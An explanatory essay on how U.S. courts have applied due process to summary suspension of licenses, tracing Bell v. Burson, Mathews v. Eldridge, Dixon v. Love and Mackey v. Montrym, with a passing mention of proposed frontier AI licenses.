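# Summary suspension of licenses pending a later hearing

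## Suspending a license before a hearing, and what due process asks

American governments license drivers, doctors, horse trainers and banks. Normally, they hold a hearing before deciding whether to take a license away. In a summary suspension, the government suspends the license at once and gives the holder a chance to contest the facts later. The Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the legal dispute over summary suspension is mostly about whether a later hearing can satisfy that rule. The same question would arise for proposed frontier AI licenses, which developers would need to train or deploy the most capable AI models.

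The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) describes how Illinois suspended driver's licenses in the 1970s. The state gave drivers points for each traffic conviction. When a driver had enough points, the Secretary of State could suspend his license based on the office's own records and mail him a notice. This was an *ex parte* decision, meaning that the decision maker had heard only one side. A driver who objected could request a full hearing in writing, and the Secretary then had 20 days to schedule it for a date "as early as practical". Until the hearing, he could not drive unless he qualified for a restricted permit for hardship or commercial work.

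A suspension withdraws a license temporarily, while a revocation withdraws it for good or until the holder qualifies again. In Illinois, a driver with 20 to 44 points faced a suspension of up to two months, and one with more than 110 faced revocation for at least a year. A denial is a refusal to issue a license, and a fine leaves the holder licensed. New York's harness-racing law listed all four as separate powers of the racing commission. The word "summary" refers only to timing, so a state can also revoke a license summarily, as Illinois did. Some summary suspensions are interim measures while an agency decides whether to revoke, and others are the whole penalty and last a couple of weeks.

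### When a license is property

Due process protects only life, liberty and property, so a license holder who wants a hearing must first show that the license counts as one of these, usually property. The usual test comes from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a teaching job. David Roth taught political science at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year appointment that ended on June 30, 1969. The university told him that it would not rehire him and gave no reason. Roth sued for a statement of reasons and a hearing, and he lost. The Court held that wanting the job or expecting to keep it did not make it his property. He needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement", and such claims come from a source outside the Constitution, usually a statute. Wisconsin law let universities discharge tenured teachers only for cause, but it gave Roth no right to a job after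 his appointment ended.

Most licenses resemble tenure more than they resemble Roth's appointment. New York's racing authorities, for example, could take away a horse trainer's license only on grounds listed in the statute, such as drugging a horse or negligently failing to stop someone else from doing so. A trainer could therefore expect to keep his license unless someone proved misconduct, and in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough to make the license property. If New York had let the racing board withdraw licenses for any reason or none, a trainer's claim would have looked much like Roth's. The way a legislature writes the grounds for suspension therefore largely determines whether the Constitution's due process requirements apply.

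Courts once sorted benefits into rights and privileges, and due process did not apply to the withdrawal of a privilege. A federal appeals court used that reasoning about government jobs in *Bailey v. Richardson*, which *Roth* discusses as a leading case of its day. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court treated welfare payments as a statutory entitlement that New York could not cut off without due process. By 1972 the Court had, in its own words, "fully and finally rejected" the distinction between rights and privileges. A state may have no duty to offer a benefit, but once its statute promises the benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, the state cannot take it from a person who meets them without due process.

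New York's lawyers still made the privilege argument in their *Barchi* brief, telling the Court that a trainer who accepts a license also accepts the procedures for suspending it. Justice William Brennan, writing separately for four of the nine justices, noted that the majority did not mention this argument.

### Bell v. Burson

On November 24, 1968, a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of a car in Sparks, Georgia. The driver, Paul Bell, was a clergyman who covered three rural communities by car. He had no liability insurance, and Georgia did not require him to have any. When the U.S. Supreme Court heard his case, *Bell v. Burson* (1971), his lawyer, Elizabeth Rindskopf, told the justices that the girl had failed to yield at a stop sign and that the local police chief had investigated the accident and not cited Bell.

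The girl's parents filed an accident report claiming $5,000 in damages. Based on that report, Georgia's Director of Public Safety told Bell that under the state's Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act he would lose his license and registration unless he had been insured at the time of the accident, deposited $5,000 in cash or bond, or produced a notarized release from liability. A driver who put up the deposit also had to prove that he could pay future claims, while one who settled with the injured party did not.

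Bell asked for a hearing because he thought the accident was unavoidable. He got one, but the Director would consider only whether Bell's car had been in the accident, whether he had complied with the law, and whether he came within one of its exceptions (a legally parked car, for example). Rindskopf called this hearing "a nullity". Bell then appealed to a county court, where a judge heard evidence about the accident and found him free from fault. The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed, holding that fault and innocence were irrelevant under the Act.

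The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Bell. Brennan wrote for six justices, and the other three agreed with the result. Bell had not suffered a summary suspension in the strict sense, because he had a hearing before the suspension took effect. He objected that the hearing excluded the one issue he disputed, whether he was liable. Georgia's main reply was that fault played no part in its scheme, and the Court was willing to assume that the limited hearing would have been adequate if this were true. But liability mattered in nearly every other part of the Act. A release from the injured party or a court judgment that the driver was not liable would prevent a suspension or lift one already in force.

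Georgia also argued that if it had to look into fault, it could do so after suspending the license. The Court disagreed, holding that except in emergencies, "and this is not one", the state had to give notice and an appropriate hearing before the suspension took effect. This holding is why lawyers in later suspension cases kept citing *Bell*.

Bell's suspension was not an emergency measure because, as the Court had already found, the "only purpose" of the Georgia provision was to secure money for a judgment that somebody might win against the driver, not to get a bad driver off the road. If no court was likely to hold Bell liable, suspending his license protected nobody, and the extra expense of a fuller hearing could not justify ignoring liability. Because the provision's purpose was narrow, the required hearing was limited too. Georgia did not have to try the accident, only to determine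 whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against the driver in the amount claimed. The Court later described this as a finding of probable cause, which requires reasonable grounds for a belief but much less than proof.

The ruling left Georgia several options. The state could add the question of fault to its existing hearing, delay suspension until the damages suit was over, or abandon the scheme. It could even have refused a license to every driver without insurance, because that rule would have applied to everyone and required no judgment about any one driver's accident. On July 9, 1971, in *Burson v. Bell*, the Georgia Court of Appeals withdrew its earlier decision, affirmed the order giving Bell back his license and registration, and returned the matter to the Department of Public Safety for the inquiry it should have made.

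Within months of *Bell*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar Utah law in *Jennings v. Mahoney* (1971). The Court saw a substantial question whether Utah's procedure, as written, met the standard of *Bell*. But the Utah driver had obtained a stay, an order that keeps a decision from taking effect while someone contests it, and he had his hearing in court while the stay was in force. A stay lets a license holder have a hearing before the suspension takes effect, even under a law that suspends first, so whether a statute permits stays can matter as much as how soon it promises a hearing.

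*Bell* is a strong precedent for license holders, but it rests on the Court's finding about the purpose of Georgia's law. A state that suspends licenses for safety reasons can argue that its law serves a different purpose, as Illinois did successfully in 1977.

### The Mathews test

In *Bell*, the U.S. Supreme Court told Georgia what to do but gave no general method for deciding how much procedure a person should get, and when. It provided one in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports, told him by letter that it believed his disability had ended, and invited him to respond. He disputed the finding in writing, but the agency stopped his payments and offered him a hearing afterward. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first. The Court ruled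 against him 6–2, with one justice not participating.

Justice Lewis Powell's opinion directs courts to weigh three things. One is the private interest, or what the person stands to lose and for how long. Eldridge would get full back payments if he won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. But more than a year could pass between the last payment and a decision after a hearing, and the Court conceded that the hardship might be significant. Brennan, in dissent, thought this greatly understated the harm. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

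Courts must also weigh the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result and the probable value of more procedure. These are separate questions, and a person can lose on the second even where mistakes are fairly common, because a hearing may not be a good way to catch them. Disability decisions relied mostly on written reports by doctors, and Powell thought live testimony would add little. He considered the typical case and set aside the rare one in which a witness's honesty was in doubt. The parties offered error rates, but these ranged from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions, depending on what was counted, and the Court gave them limited weight.

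The last factor is the government's interest, which includes the program's purpose and the money and staff that extra hearings would require. If payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one. Powell added that cost alone does not decide the outcome. In license cases, the government's interest also includes public safety, which tends to count for much more than the cost of hearing officers.

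Disability benefits are an imperfect comparison for licenses because the government can repay a year of missed benefits, but it has no similar way to give back a year of driving or the customers a business lost while its license was suspended. The Court acknowledged this about drivers in *Dixon*, but the point did not change the result.

### Two starting points

The test has no common unit for weighing safety against lost income, so the result depends heavily on the judge's starting point, and the Court had given two different ones.

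*Bell* and *Roth* start from the rule that a hearing comes first. *Roth* described the right to "some kind of prior hearing" as paramount and allowed exceptions only for extraordinary situations, where a valid government interest justifies the delay. It also said that weighing interests helps determine the form of the hearing, but that the need for some opportunity to be heard beforehand does not depend on such a narrow balance. On this view, the government has to explain why it could not wait.

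In *Mathews*, by contrast, the individual has to explain why his case is exceptional. Powell wrote of an "ordinary principle" that an agency may act against a person before an evidentiary hearing, so long as it has first given him some lesser procedure. By an evidentiary hearing he meant the kind that *Goldberg* had required before a state stopped welfare payments: notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to confront witnesses, a lawyer if the person hires one, an impartial decision maker, and a reasoned decision based on the evidence at the hearing. By 1976 the Court had required such a hearing before a temporary loss only in *Goldberg*, where the people affected might have had nothing to live on while they waited.

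Strictly read, the two statements are compatible. Something less than an evidentiary hearing can still be some kind of hearing, and Eldridge had received a warning, a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer before his checks stopped. Bell won only a right to a brief inquiry into probable cause. The statements conflict when an agency offers no process at all before it suspends a license. A judge who starts from *Bell* will ask whether there was an emergency, but one who starts from *Mathews* may weigh the lack of any prior hearing like any other procedural question, and a state with a plausible safety reason and decent records will then often win.

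That second reading goes further than Eldridge's facts required, and not all the justices accepted it. In *Barchi* (1979), four justices led by Brennan still quoted the "extraordinary situations" rule. Yet in each of the five main suspension cases between 1977 and 1997, the Court let the government act before a full hearing. It insisted instead, most firmly in *Barchi*, on a prompt hearing afterward.

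## Dixon v. Love (1977): a truck driver with too many convictions

In June 1975 Illinois told Dennis Love, a 25-year-old truck driver from Chicago, that it was revoking his license for repeated traffic convictions. Love sued because the Secretary of State's office had not given him a chance to speak first. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him without dissent on May 16, 1977, a little over a year after *Mathews*.

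### How Illinois counted

Illinois law listed 18 grounds on which the Secretary of State could suspend or revoke a license "without preliminary hearing". One ground was three convictions within 12 months for moving violations, which included speeding but not driving without a taillight. Another ground covered drivers whose repeated collisions or convictions showed a lack of "ordinary and reasonable care" or "disrespect for the traffic laws".

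Two officials could easily disagree about whether a record shows disrespect, so the Secretary wrote regulations that replaced most of that judgment with arithmetic. The more serious an offense was, the more points it carried. For drivers with three convictions in a year, a table turned the total into a penalty:

| Points | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 20 to 44 | Suspension of up to 2 months |
| 45 to 74 | Suspension of up to 3 months |
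| 75 to 89 | Suspension of up to 6 months |
| 90 to 99 | Suspension of up to 9 months |
| 100 to 109 | Suspension of up to 12 months |
| Over 110 | Revocation for at least 12 months |

A second suspension within ten years lasted twice as long. If it came within five years, the Secretary could revoke the license instead. After a third suspension within ten years, the Secretary had to revoke the license, under a regulation saying the driver "shall be revoked".

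The office worked from the convictions that courts reported to it and had no authority to look into the circumstances behind them. A driver who asked for a hearing after receiving notice could have it in Cook or Sangamon County and could appeal the result to the Illinois courts.

### Love's record

Illinois first suspended Love's license in November 1969, for two months, after three convictions within a year. He was then convicted of driving during the suspension, and in March 1970 the state suspended his license for another two months. He had no further citations for more than four years. In August 1974 police ticketed him twice for speeding, and he was convicted on both tickets that fall. He got a third speeding ticket on February 12, 1975. On March 27 the Secretary's office warned him by letter that he would lose his license if he was convicted again, and four days later he was convicted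 on the February ticket. The warning came too late to prevent that offense and at best gave him a reason to fight the charge.

At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, Love's lawyer, James Latturner, said his client had 71 points, 49 of them from the last three tickets. Under the point table, 71 points meant a suspension of up to three months. But this would have been Love's third suspension in ten years, which made revocation mandatory, so the Secretary revoked the license instead.

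The office mailed the notice on May 28. Love received it on June 3, and the revocation took effect on June 6. He sued in federal court on June 5 without asking the Secretary for a hearing. The court temporarily blocked the revocation on the condition that he apply for a hardship permit. He applied on June 10 and got the permit on July 25.

A three-judge federal district court ruled in his favor. It reasoned that the statute made revocation depend on whether a driver actually lacked care or respect for the law, and that *Bell v. Burson* required a hearing on that question before the state revoked the license. Illinois appealed directly to the Supreme Court.

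### What a driver loses, and the restricted permits

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for seven of the eight participating justices. Love agreed that the hearing Illinois offered after a revocation was adequate, so the only issue was timing, which Blackmun resolved using the three Mathews factors.

On the private interest, Justice Blackmun conceded that the state cannot give back lost weeks of driving, but he thought a license was less vital than payments a family may need to eat. He also relied on the restricted permits, because they went to the people a suspension would hurt most.

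Illinois had two kinds of permit. Any driver could apply for a hardship permit to drive between home and work, or "within other proper limits". A commercial driver could keep driving for his job unless he had five offenses, at least two of them in a commercial vehicle in the course of his work. To use the commercial exception, he had to send the Secretary an affidavit within 25 days or request a hearing.

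Latturner, Love's lawyer, said the Secretary's own records classified Love as a commercial driver, so the office knew it was taking away a truck driver's livelihood over three tickets when the law allowed him five. Patricia Rosen, for Illinois, replied that the office could not tell which vehicle a driver was in when ticketed. It assumed he was off duty unless he said otherwise, and Love had sent no affidavit. Blackmun accepted the state's view of the statute. He reasoned that because the exceptions applied only after the initial decision, a revocation was not "erroneous" even if the driver later qualified for a permit.

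A trucker who is entitled to keep working but loses several weeks' pay while the state processes his application has suffered a real loss, even if the delay isn't called an error. Love waited 45 days for his permit, and Latturner said it came that quickly because the district court had ordered a special hearing. Normally, he said, the hardship request was part of the full hearing, and in his office's experience a decision took between three and a half months and more than nine months. Rosen thought that three or four weeks would probably be enough for a hardship permit, and said that a commercial driver who asked for a hearing could keep driving for work until it was over. The Court did not decide which account was right, and it counted the permits in the state's favor without considering how quickly drivers got them.

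Illinois has since changed both the permits and the hearing schedule. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Hearings*, a section of the state's vehicle code, a hearing must begin within 90 days of the driver's written request, and the Secretary must issue an order within 90 days after it ends. These deadlines are much firmer than the old promise of a date "as early as practical", though a driver could still wait six months for a decision. Truck drivers are worse off under the permit rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Discretionary authority to suspend or revoke license or permit* still lets the Secretary act without a preliminary hearing, but the occupational permit no longer covers drivers who need a commercial license, and the Secretary may not give them a restricted permit to drive a commercial vehicle. A trucker in Love's position today would therefore have a stronger private interest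 than the one Blackmun weighed, but would probably still lose because the other two factors did more to decide the case.

### Why Love could only ask for leniency

The Secretary's office could punish a driver for something he had not done, or apply the wrong penalty to what he had done. The traffic courts had dealt with the first risk. Love had the opportunity for a full judicial hearing on every ticket, and Latturner told the justices that he was not contesting the findings of guilt. Choosing the penalty was mostly a matter of counting, and a driver could point out a clerk's miscount in a letter.

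Blackmun concluded that Love was really asking to appear in person and persuade the Secretary to depart from his own regulations. He wrote that such a meeting "might make the licensee feel that he has received more personal attention" but would not protect any legal right. A hearing reduces error only if there are facts to settle, and Love did not dispute the facts.

Latturner had tried to answer this argument in advance. He was asking only for an informal conversation with someone in the Secretary's office before the revocation took effect, not a full evidentiary hearing. He also argued that deciding whether a person broke the rules is separate from deciding what to do about it. A parole board, for instance, may have to hear a parolee who admits the violation, because it still has to decide whether to send him back to prison. The Illinois statute, headed "discretionary authority", likewise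 let the Secretary do nothing, or suspend a license he could have revoked.

The parole comparison is a good one, but the Secretary had already made that choice for every driver when he wrote the regulations. If he had still been making it driver by driver, the comparison would have been hard to answer. One justice asked Rosen whether a driver had any way "to plead for mercy". She said he did, but only after the suspension or revocation. The regulation left no room for mercy beforehand for a driver with three suspensions in ten years, so the failure to hear a plea could not have produced a wrong result under Illinois law, though the result may still have been harsh.

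### Safety and the cost of delay

Blackmun wrote that if drivers could postpone a suspension by requesting a hearing, they would do so routinely. He gave much more weight to highway safety and "the prompt removal of a safety hazard". He distinguished *Bell* on the same ground, since Georgia had suspended licenses there only to secure money for accident victims.

Latturner argued that there was no emergency. Love had no accidents on his record, as far as his lawyer could tell, and the commercial exception would have let him do most of his driving anyway. The argument is also supported by the 67 days Illinois let pass between Love's last conviction and the date his revocation took effect, which left time for a short conversation. Latturner pointed out that many states postponed a suspension when the driver asked for a hearing, and could schedule the hearing as quickly as they liked.

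The Court asked whether the public interests were "sufficiently visible and weighty" to let the decision take effect before a hearing, rather than whether there was an emergency. That standard is easier for a state to meet than the one in *Bell*. It was enough that the law was designed to remove drivers who would not or could not follow the rules, and that Love's convictions put him in that group. Illinois did not have to show that Love himself was likely to cause a crash.

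### Rules in place of a hearing

Blackmun also praised the regulations. When a statute gives an official broad discretion, he wrote, deciding case by case "may not be the best way to assure fairness". The Secretary had "commendably" narrowed a vague standard by making rules. Drivers could know more precisely what would lead the state to take their licenses, and the state would treat drivers with similar records alike. Blackmun thought the hearing that the district court wanted would make the system less fair, because a hearing officer would have to form a personal opinion about each driver's "disrespect". He added in a footnote that rules may be especially valuable when an agency has to act summarily.

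The oral argument suggests that the notice was less precise than he made it sound. Justice John Paul Stevens asked how an ordinary driver could find out his point total, and Rosen said the driver would have to call the office or check its records. Latturner said that a driver could buy a copy of his record for $2, but that it did not list points, and that he had worked out Love's total himself from the regulations. The parties' filings did not include the full schedule of points. This mattered less for Love than it might have for someone else, because his revocation depended on the number of his suspensions, which he could count himself.

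The rules could also produce odd results. Latturner pointed out that a driver might get 14 speeding convictions in seven years and keep his license if no three fell within 12 months. Three tickets in 365 days meant a suspension, but four in 368 days might not. One justice replied that this happens whenever a legislature draws a line, and he thought it reasonable to treat three violations in six months as worse than three in six years.

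Love is good evidence that an agency can reduce how much individual process it owes by writing clear rules in advance. But the arithmetic was reliable only because courts had already established the convictions behind it. If a regulation required suspension after three "serious safety lapses", and the agency's own staff decided what counted as a lapse, the penalty would be just as automatic as Love's. But nobody outside the agency would have checked the facts, so Blackmun's reasons for thinking error unlikely would mostly no longer apply.

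### Stevens and Brennan

Stevens joined Blackmun's opinion but also wrote a short concurrence, which Justice Thurgood Marshall joined, to explain how little he thought the Court had decided. The district court had held that a state may not revoke a license based on an *ex parte* finding that certain facts "indicate" disrespect for the traffic laws. Stevens said the Court did not disagree with that holding. The district court had mistaken which part of the regulation Illinois used. It thought the Secretary had judged Love's attitude, when he had applied the mandatory rule for three suspensions.

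Brennan agreed only with the result. He started from *Bell*'s requirement of a prior hearing, not the *Mathews* test, and found that the requirement did not apply because a hearing was "unnecessary to establish what was already clear". By his reasoning, Love would have lost even if the Court had given road safety no weight. Blackmun's opinion, by contrast, allows the interest in safety to justify some uncertainty about the facts.

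So three of the eight justices tied the outcome to revocation being mandatory. The other five signed an opinion that described the Illinois system as "largely automatic", which is a looser condition. A driver whose license was revoked after a second suspension, when the Secretary could have suspended it again, would have had a better case than Love, though it is hard to say whether he would have won.

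### When the facts are in dispute

Love did not dispute any fact that mattered, so the Court did not decide what a state must do when a driver disputes the facts. Blackmun's analysis relied mostly on the driver's earlier chance to contest the facts in court, which a driver who denies that the incident happened may not yet have had. The justices divided over this problem two years later in *Mackey v. Montrym*.

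The justices had already disagreed about the reach of *Love* by November 1977. Oregon had fired a tenured prison officer without hearing from him first, and the state's highest court held that he should have had notice of the charges and a chance to respond. In *Oregon State Penitentiary v. Jerry Hammer* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside without giving reasons and told the Oregon court to reconsider it in light of *Love*. Stevens dissented, joined by Brennan, Marshall and Justice Potter Stewart. He called *Love* "wide of the mark" because, as he read it, the decision rested on the earlier court hearings, the nearly automatic penalties and the danger on the roads, none of which had anything to do with firing a prison officer.

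Stevens's reading looks better in hindsight. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenured public employee must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer before being fired, which is close to what the Oregon court had required. One of the employees was a school security guard whom the board accused of lying on his job application about a felony conviction. He had a plausible explanation, and the Court thought a fully informed official might have decided to keep him.

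The *Loudermill* opinion keeps the leniency point from *Love*, but only in a footnote. A person still cannot insist on a hearing to ask an official to depart from legal requirements. But where the law leaves the official a choice, a prior hearing helps him decide whether a permitted action is also the right one, and the best time to influence that choice is usually before it takes effect. Latturner had made much the same argument for Love, but it failed because the regulation had already removed the choice.

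*Loudermill* applies imperfectly to licenses, because a public employer worried about keeping someone on the job can suspend him with pay until it has heard his side, and a state has no equivalent for a driver it considers dangerous. But *Loudermill* does suggest that *Love* is a weak precedent for suspending a license before a hearing when the agency still has to decide what happened or how severe the penalty should be.

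## Mackey v. Montrym (1979): a driver who refused a breath test

Donald Montrym, unlike Love, disputed the facts behind his suspension. He lost his Massachusetts license based on the arresting officer's account, and state law did not let the licensing agency consider his side first. On June 25, 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4.

### The Massachusetts rule

By 1979 every state had an implied consent law, which treats anyone who drives on a public road as having agreed to take a breath or chemical test if arrested for drunk driving. In Massachusetts the police had to warn an arrested driver that refusing the test meant a 90-day suspension. If the driver still refused, the officer immediately wrote a report giving his grounds for thinking the driver was drunk and swore to it under penalty of perjury. A witness to the refusal and the police chief also had to sign. Once the Registrar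 of Motor Vehicles received the report, he had to suspend the license. He could reject a report with a serious defect on its face, but he could not delay the suspension because the driver disputed a complete report.

The statute entitled a suspended driver to a hearing on whether the officer had reasonable grounds to think he was driving drunk, whether the officer had arrested him, and whether he had refused the test. It set no deadline for the hearing. In practice, a driver could walk into a registry office with his lawyer, hand in his license and get a hearing the same day. If the report was defective, the hearing officer returned the license immediately. Otherwise the driver had to disprove one of the three points, and if anyone needed to call witnesses, the hearing officer adjourned the hearing and the suspension continued. The Registrar told the Court that drivers got a decision within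 one or two days of receiving the suspension notice. Montrym said that a decision took seven to ten days when a driver disputed the facts.

Drinkwater-Lunn (1980), in *The Demise of the Emergency Doctrine of Procedural Due Process*, counted twelve states besides Massachusetts that suspended licenses for refusal without a prior hearing. Federal courts had struck down similar laws in Arizona, Kentucky and South Dakota.

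### What happened to Montrym

At about 8:15 p.m. on May 15, 1976, Montrym's station wagon and a motorcycle collided in Acton, Massachusetts. A police officer wrote that Montrym was "glassy eyed", unsteady on his feet, slurring his speech and smelling strongly of alcohol. He arrested Montrym at 8:30 and took him to the station, where Montrym refused a breath test at 8:45. About twenty minutes later, after talking to his lawyer, Montrym asked for the test, but the police turned him down. He later said nobody had told him about the 90-day penalty before he refused, but the officer wrote in his report that Montrym had received the warning.

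The Registrar received the report on May 25. On June 2 a state judge dismissed the drunk-driving charge, apparently because the police had refused to test Montrym when he asked. Montrym was also cleared of driving to endanger and paid a $15 fine over his missing registration. That day his lawyer wrote to the Registrar asking for a stay. The letter arrived on June 3, but the Registrar had no power to grant one and suspended the license on June 7.

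Montrym mailed in his license the next day and never asked for the same-day hearing. He appealed instead to a separate Board of Appeal, which offered him a hearing on July 6, about a month into the suspension. He gave up that appeal and brought a class action in federal court, where a judge ordered the Registrar to return the license. Montrym got it back on July 15, after 38 days. When the Supreme Court heard oral argument in *Mackey v. Montrym* in 1978, one justice suggested that Montrym had "preferred just to be a hero in the lawsuit".

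In *Montrym v. Panora* (1977), a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts had ruled 2–1 for Montrym. The panel required some chance to respond before suspension, but not a full evidentiary hearing. It suggested that the state could give drivers a fixed time to answer and then decide by a set date. After the Supreme Court decided *Love*, the Registrar asked the panel to reconsider, but the same two judges refused because Illinois had relied on court convictions in *Love*, while Massachusetts relied on a form affidavit that the driver could not rebut. Judge Levin Campbell dissented both times, and the Supreme Court's majority later adopted much of his reasoning.

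### A shorter loss than in Love

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority, which found no material difference between this case and *Love*. Applying the *Mathews* test, he first considered what the driver stood to lose. Massachusetts could suspend a license for only 90 days, much less than Illinois allowed.

The district court thought Montrym's loss was greater than Love's because Massachusetts offered no hardship permits. Burger replied that the permits had mattered in Illinois because drivers there waited so long for a hearing. A Massachusetts driver could get a hearing immediately, so he needed a permit less.

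This is a fair answer for a driver whose hearing ends the same day, but a weaker one for a driver who has to wait for witnesses and cannot drive to work in the meantime. Montrym had sworn that he needed his license to earn a living, and nobody contradicted him. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out in his dissent that losing a license for even one day can seriously harm someone whose job depends on driving. But if the hearings were as quick as Montrym himself estimated, the majority was right that most drivers in Massachusetts would lose less than most drivers in Illinois.

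### The officer's word

The risk of error was the harder question because no court had established the facts in the police report, but Burger thought the report was reliable. The officer knew firsthand about the arrest and the refusal, and a second officer had witnessed the refusal. Police officers are trained observers, and one who made an unlawful arrest or lied in the report risked a lawsuit or prosecution. The driver would usually have had an informal chance to explain himself during the arrest.

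Burger concluded that the earlier procedure generally needs only to provide "a reasonably reliable basis" for believing the official's account when a prompt hearing is available afterward. Like Powell in *Mathews*, he looked at the ordinary case, in which he thought a mistake or a lie by the officer was unlikely. Campbell had been even more confident in the district court, where he said there would be nothing to try about a refusal in 999 cases out of 1,000. He thought a sober driver would take the test and sue for false arrest. The other two judges replied that this reasoning came close to assuming that anyone who invokes the right to remain silent must be guilty.

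Stewart, joined by Justices Brennan, Marshall and Stevens, answered that the driver had also been there and knew what happened. When the driver's and officer's accounts differ, someone has to decide whom to believe, and a hearing is well suited to that. The arresting officer is one of the two witnesses, so telling him the driver's side at the police station is not a hearing before a neutral person. Even Eldridge had been able to answer the agency in writing before it acted.

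The majority is probably right that few drivers who refuse a test later deny it. But penalties for lying do not prevent honest mistakes, or disagreements about what counts as a refusal. At oral argument, a justice described a driver who wants to speak to his lawyer first and agrees to the test 25 minutes later. The state's lawyer, Mitchell Sikora, first said this would not be a refusal, but soon afterward said he thought it would be. He later agreed that refusal was "a very circumstantial question". His answers are difficult to reconcile with Burger's view that suspensions rested on "objective facts".

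Montrym's case also involved more of a factual dispute than Burger allowed. Burger wrote that Montrym admitted the initial refusal and was raising only legal questions, such as whether his later request for a test canceled it. But Montrym also denied receiving the warning that the statute required, which Burger mentioned only in a footnote. Stewart was right that this was a factual dispute. The same-day hearing might not have covered it, because the warning was not one of the three listed issues.

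Burger also argued against letting drivers respond before the suspension. The Registrar already checked each report for errors on its face, and he could not delay a suspension just because the driver disputed the facts. A written response would therefore be "an exercise in futility". The June 2 letter supports this argument, since it arrived four days before the suspension and did not prevent it.

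Stewart replied that the Registrar's lack of discretion was part of the scheme Montrym was challenging. His reply is convincing, because a state should not be able to justify denying a hearing by passing a law that makes the hearing useless. Illinois had won with an argument similar to Massachusetts's in *Love*, but there the fixed rule only set the penalty for offenses that courts had already established. The Massachusetts rule also settled whose version of the facts would count until the later hearing.

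### A penalty for not cooperating

Burger cited stipulated figures showing that drunk drivers accounted for 283 of the 884 traffic deaths in Massachusetts in 1975, and noted that this was more than the number killed in the DC-10 crash at O'Hare Airport the month before the decision. The Court had long let governments seize mislabeled drugs and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, and Burger thought a state had at least as much interest in removing drunk drivers from the road. He said that summary suspension deterred drunk driving, gave drivers a reason to take a test that produced reliable evidence for trial, and took drivers who refused the test off the road.

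These figures show that drunk driving killed many people, but not that suspending licenses before a hearing saved lives. Stewart stressed that a driver who took the test and failed kept his license until he was convicted. So the state let drivers keep driving when it had the best evidence against them, and suspended the licenses of others who might have been sober. Massachusetts did not even allow prosecutors to use a refusal as evidence that a driver was drunk. Stewart concluded that the suspension was a punishment for not cooperating with the police, not a way to remove dangerous drivers from the road.

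The dates in Montrym's case support Stewart. The police report took ten days to reach the Registrar, who took another 13 to suspend the license, so the state let Montrym drive for 23 days after his arrest, even if he was a danger to the public. His lawyer, Robert Hagopian, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the state had no interest in getting drunk drivers off the road immediately, because about 95 percent of them entered a rehabilitation program after conviction and kept driving. A justice replied that drivers who refused the test did not keep driving, at least for 90 days.

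Burger answered that a state may reward drivers who take the test, and that due process does not require an "all or nothing" approach to road safety. This is a good reply to the charge that the law was irrational. It does less to explain why the suspension had to come before the hearing, since a driver who expects a later penalty also has a reason to cooperate. The food comparison doesn't help much either. As Wright points out in *Summary Driver's License Suspensions* (1986), seized food stays spoiled, but a driver arrested for drunk driving may or may not drive drunk again, whatever happens to his license.

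Stewart has the better argument, though the suspension did serve safety indirectly by helping the state convict drunk drivers. His objection is much weaker against a law that suspends drivers for failing the test. Indiana suspended drivers whose tests showed a blood alcohol level of at least 0.10 percent, and its supreme court upheld the law in *Ruge v. Kovach* (1984), relying on Burger's opinion. A judge had to find probable cause before the suspension, so someone other than the police checked the case first.

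The justices disagreed about the legal rule as well as the danger. Stewart started from *Bell* and read its emergency exception as depending on how much harm a delay would do, not simply on how important the government's goal was. Burger thought, as Blackmun had in *Love*, that highway safety was enough to distinguish *Bell*. Drinkwater-Lunn argued that the Court had in effect abandoned the emergency rule. In her account, the Court had first used the Mathews test to decide what kind of prior hearing a person should get, and was now using it to decide whether to require one at all.

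### Would a prior hearing reward refusal?

Because there was little emergency, the state's case for suspending licenses before a hearing depended heavily on how drivers would behave. Burger thought that if drivers could keep their licenses until a hearing, more of them would refuse the test and demand a hearing to buy time, and the extra hearings would be expensive. In his dissent in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, Campbell noted that about 300 drivers refused the test each month. He wrote that refusing was already attractive because drunk drivers could often talk their way out of a conviction when the police had no test result. Sikora told the justices that about one in three arrested drivers refused even when the state enforced the law.

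Stewart thought a three-month suspension was enough to persuade most drivers to take the test, provided they knew about it and knew that a good result might end the case. He also objected on principle that a state may not withhold a hearing to pressure people into obeying its rules, and that almost any hearing could be called a source of delay and expense.

One justice asked Sikora what the state would lose by giving the driver a date five or six days away and suspending his license then unless he had a good defense. Sikora said very few people would take the test and everyone would ask for a hearing. Asked how an immediate suspension differed from one three days later, he said a driver who could avoid the test for the moment would hope to find a way out before the hearing. Hagopian said Massachusetts already gave drivers 14 days' notice and a chance to object before revoking licenses under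 several other statutes. At a district court hearing, Campbell had suggested that the Registrar could write to drivers and give them five days to ask for a hearing, though he later voted for the state.

Neither side had much evidence on deterrence. Wright argued that whether summary suspension deters drivers is an empirical question, and that courts were answering it by quoting the Supreme Court. He cited a 1982 review of research on drunk driving, which found that more certain punishment reduced drinking and driving but found almost no evidence about whether faster punishment did. It also estimated the probability of arrest at 0.00044, about one in 2,300. If drivers face so little risk of arrest, the date of a hearing probably has little effect on whether they drive drunk. It could still affect whether they take the test after arrest, which mattered more to the state's argument.

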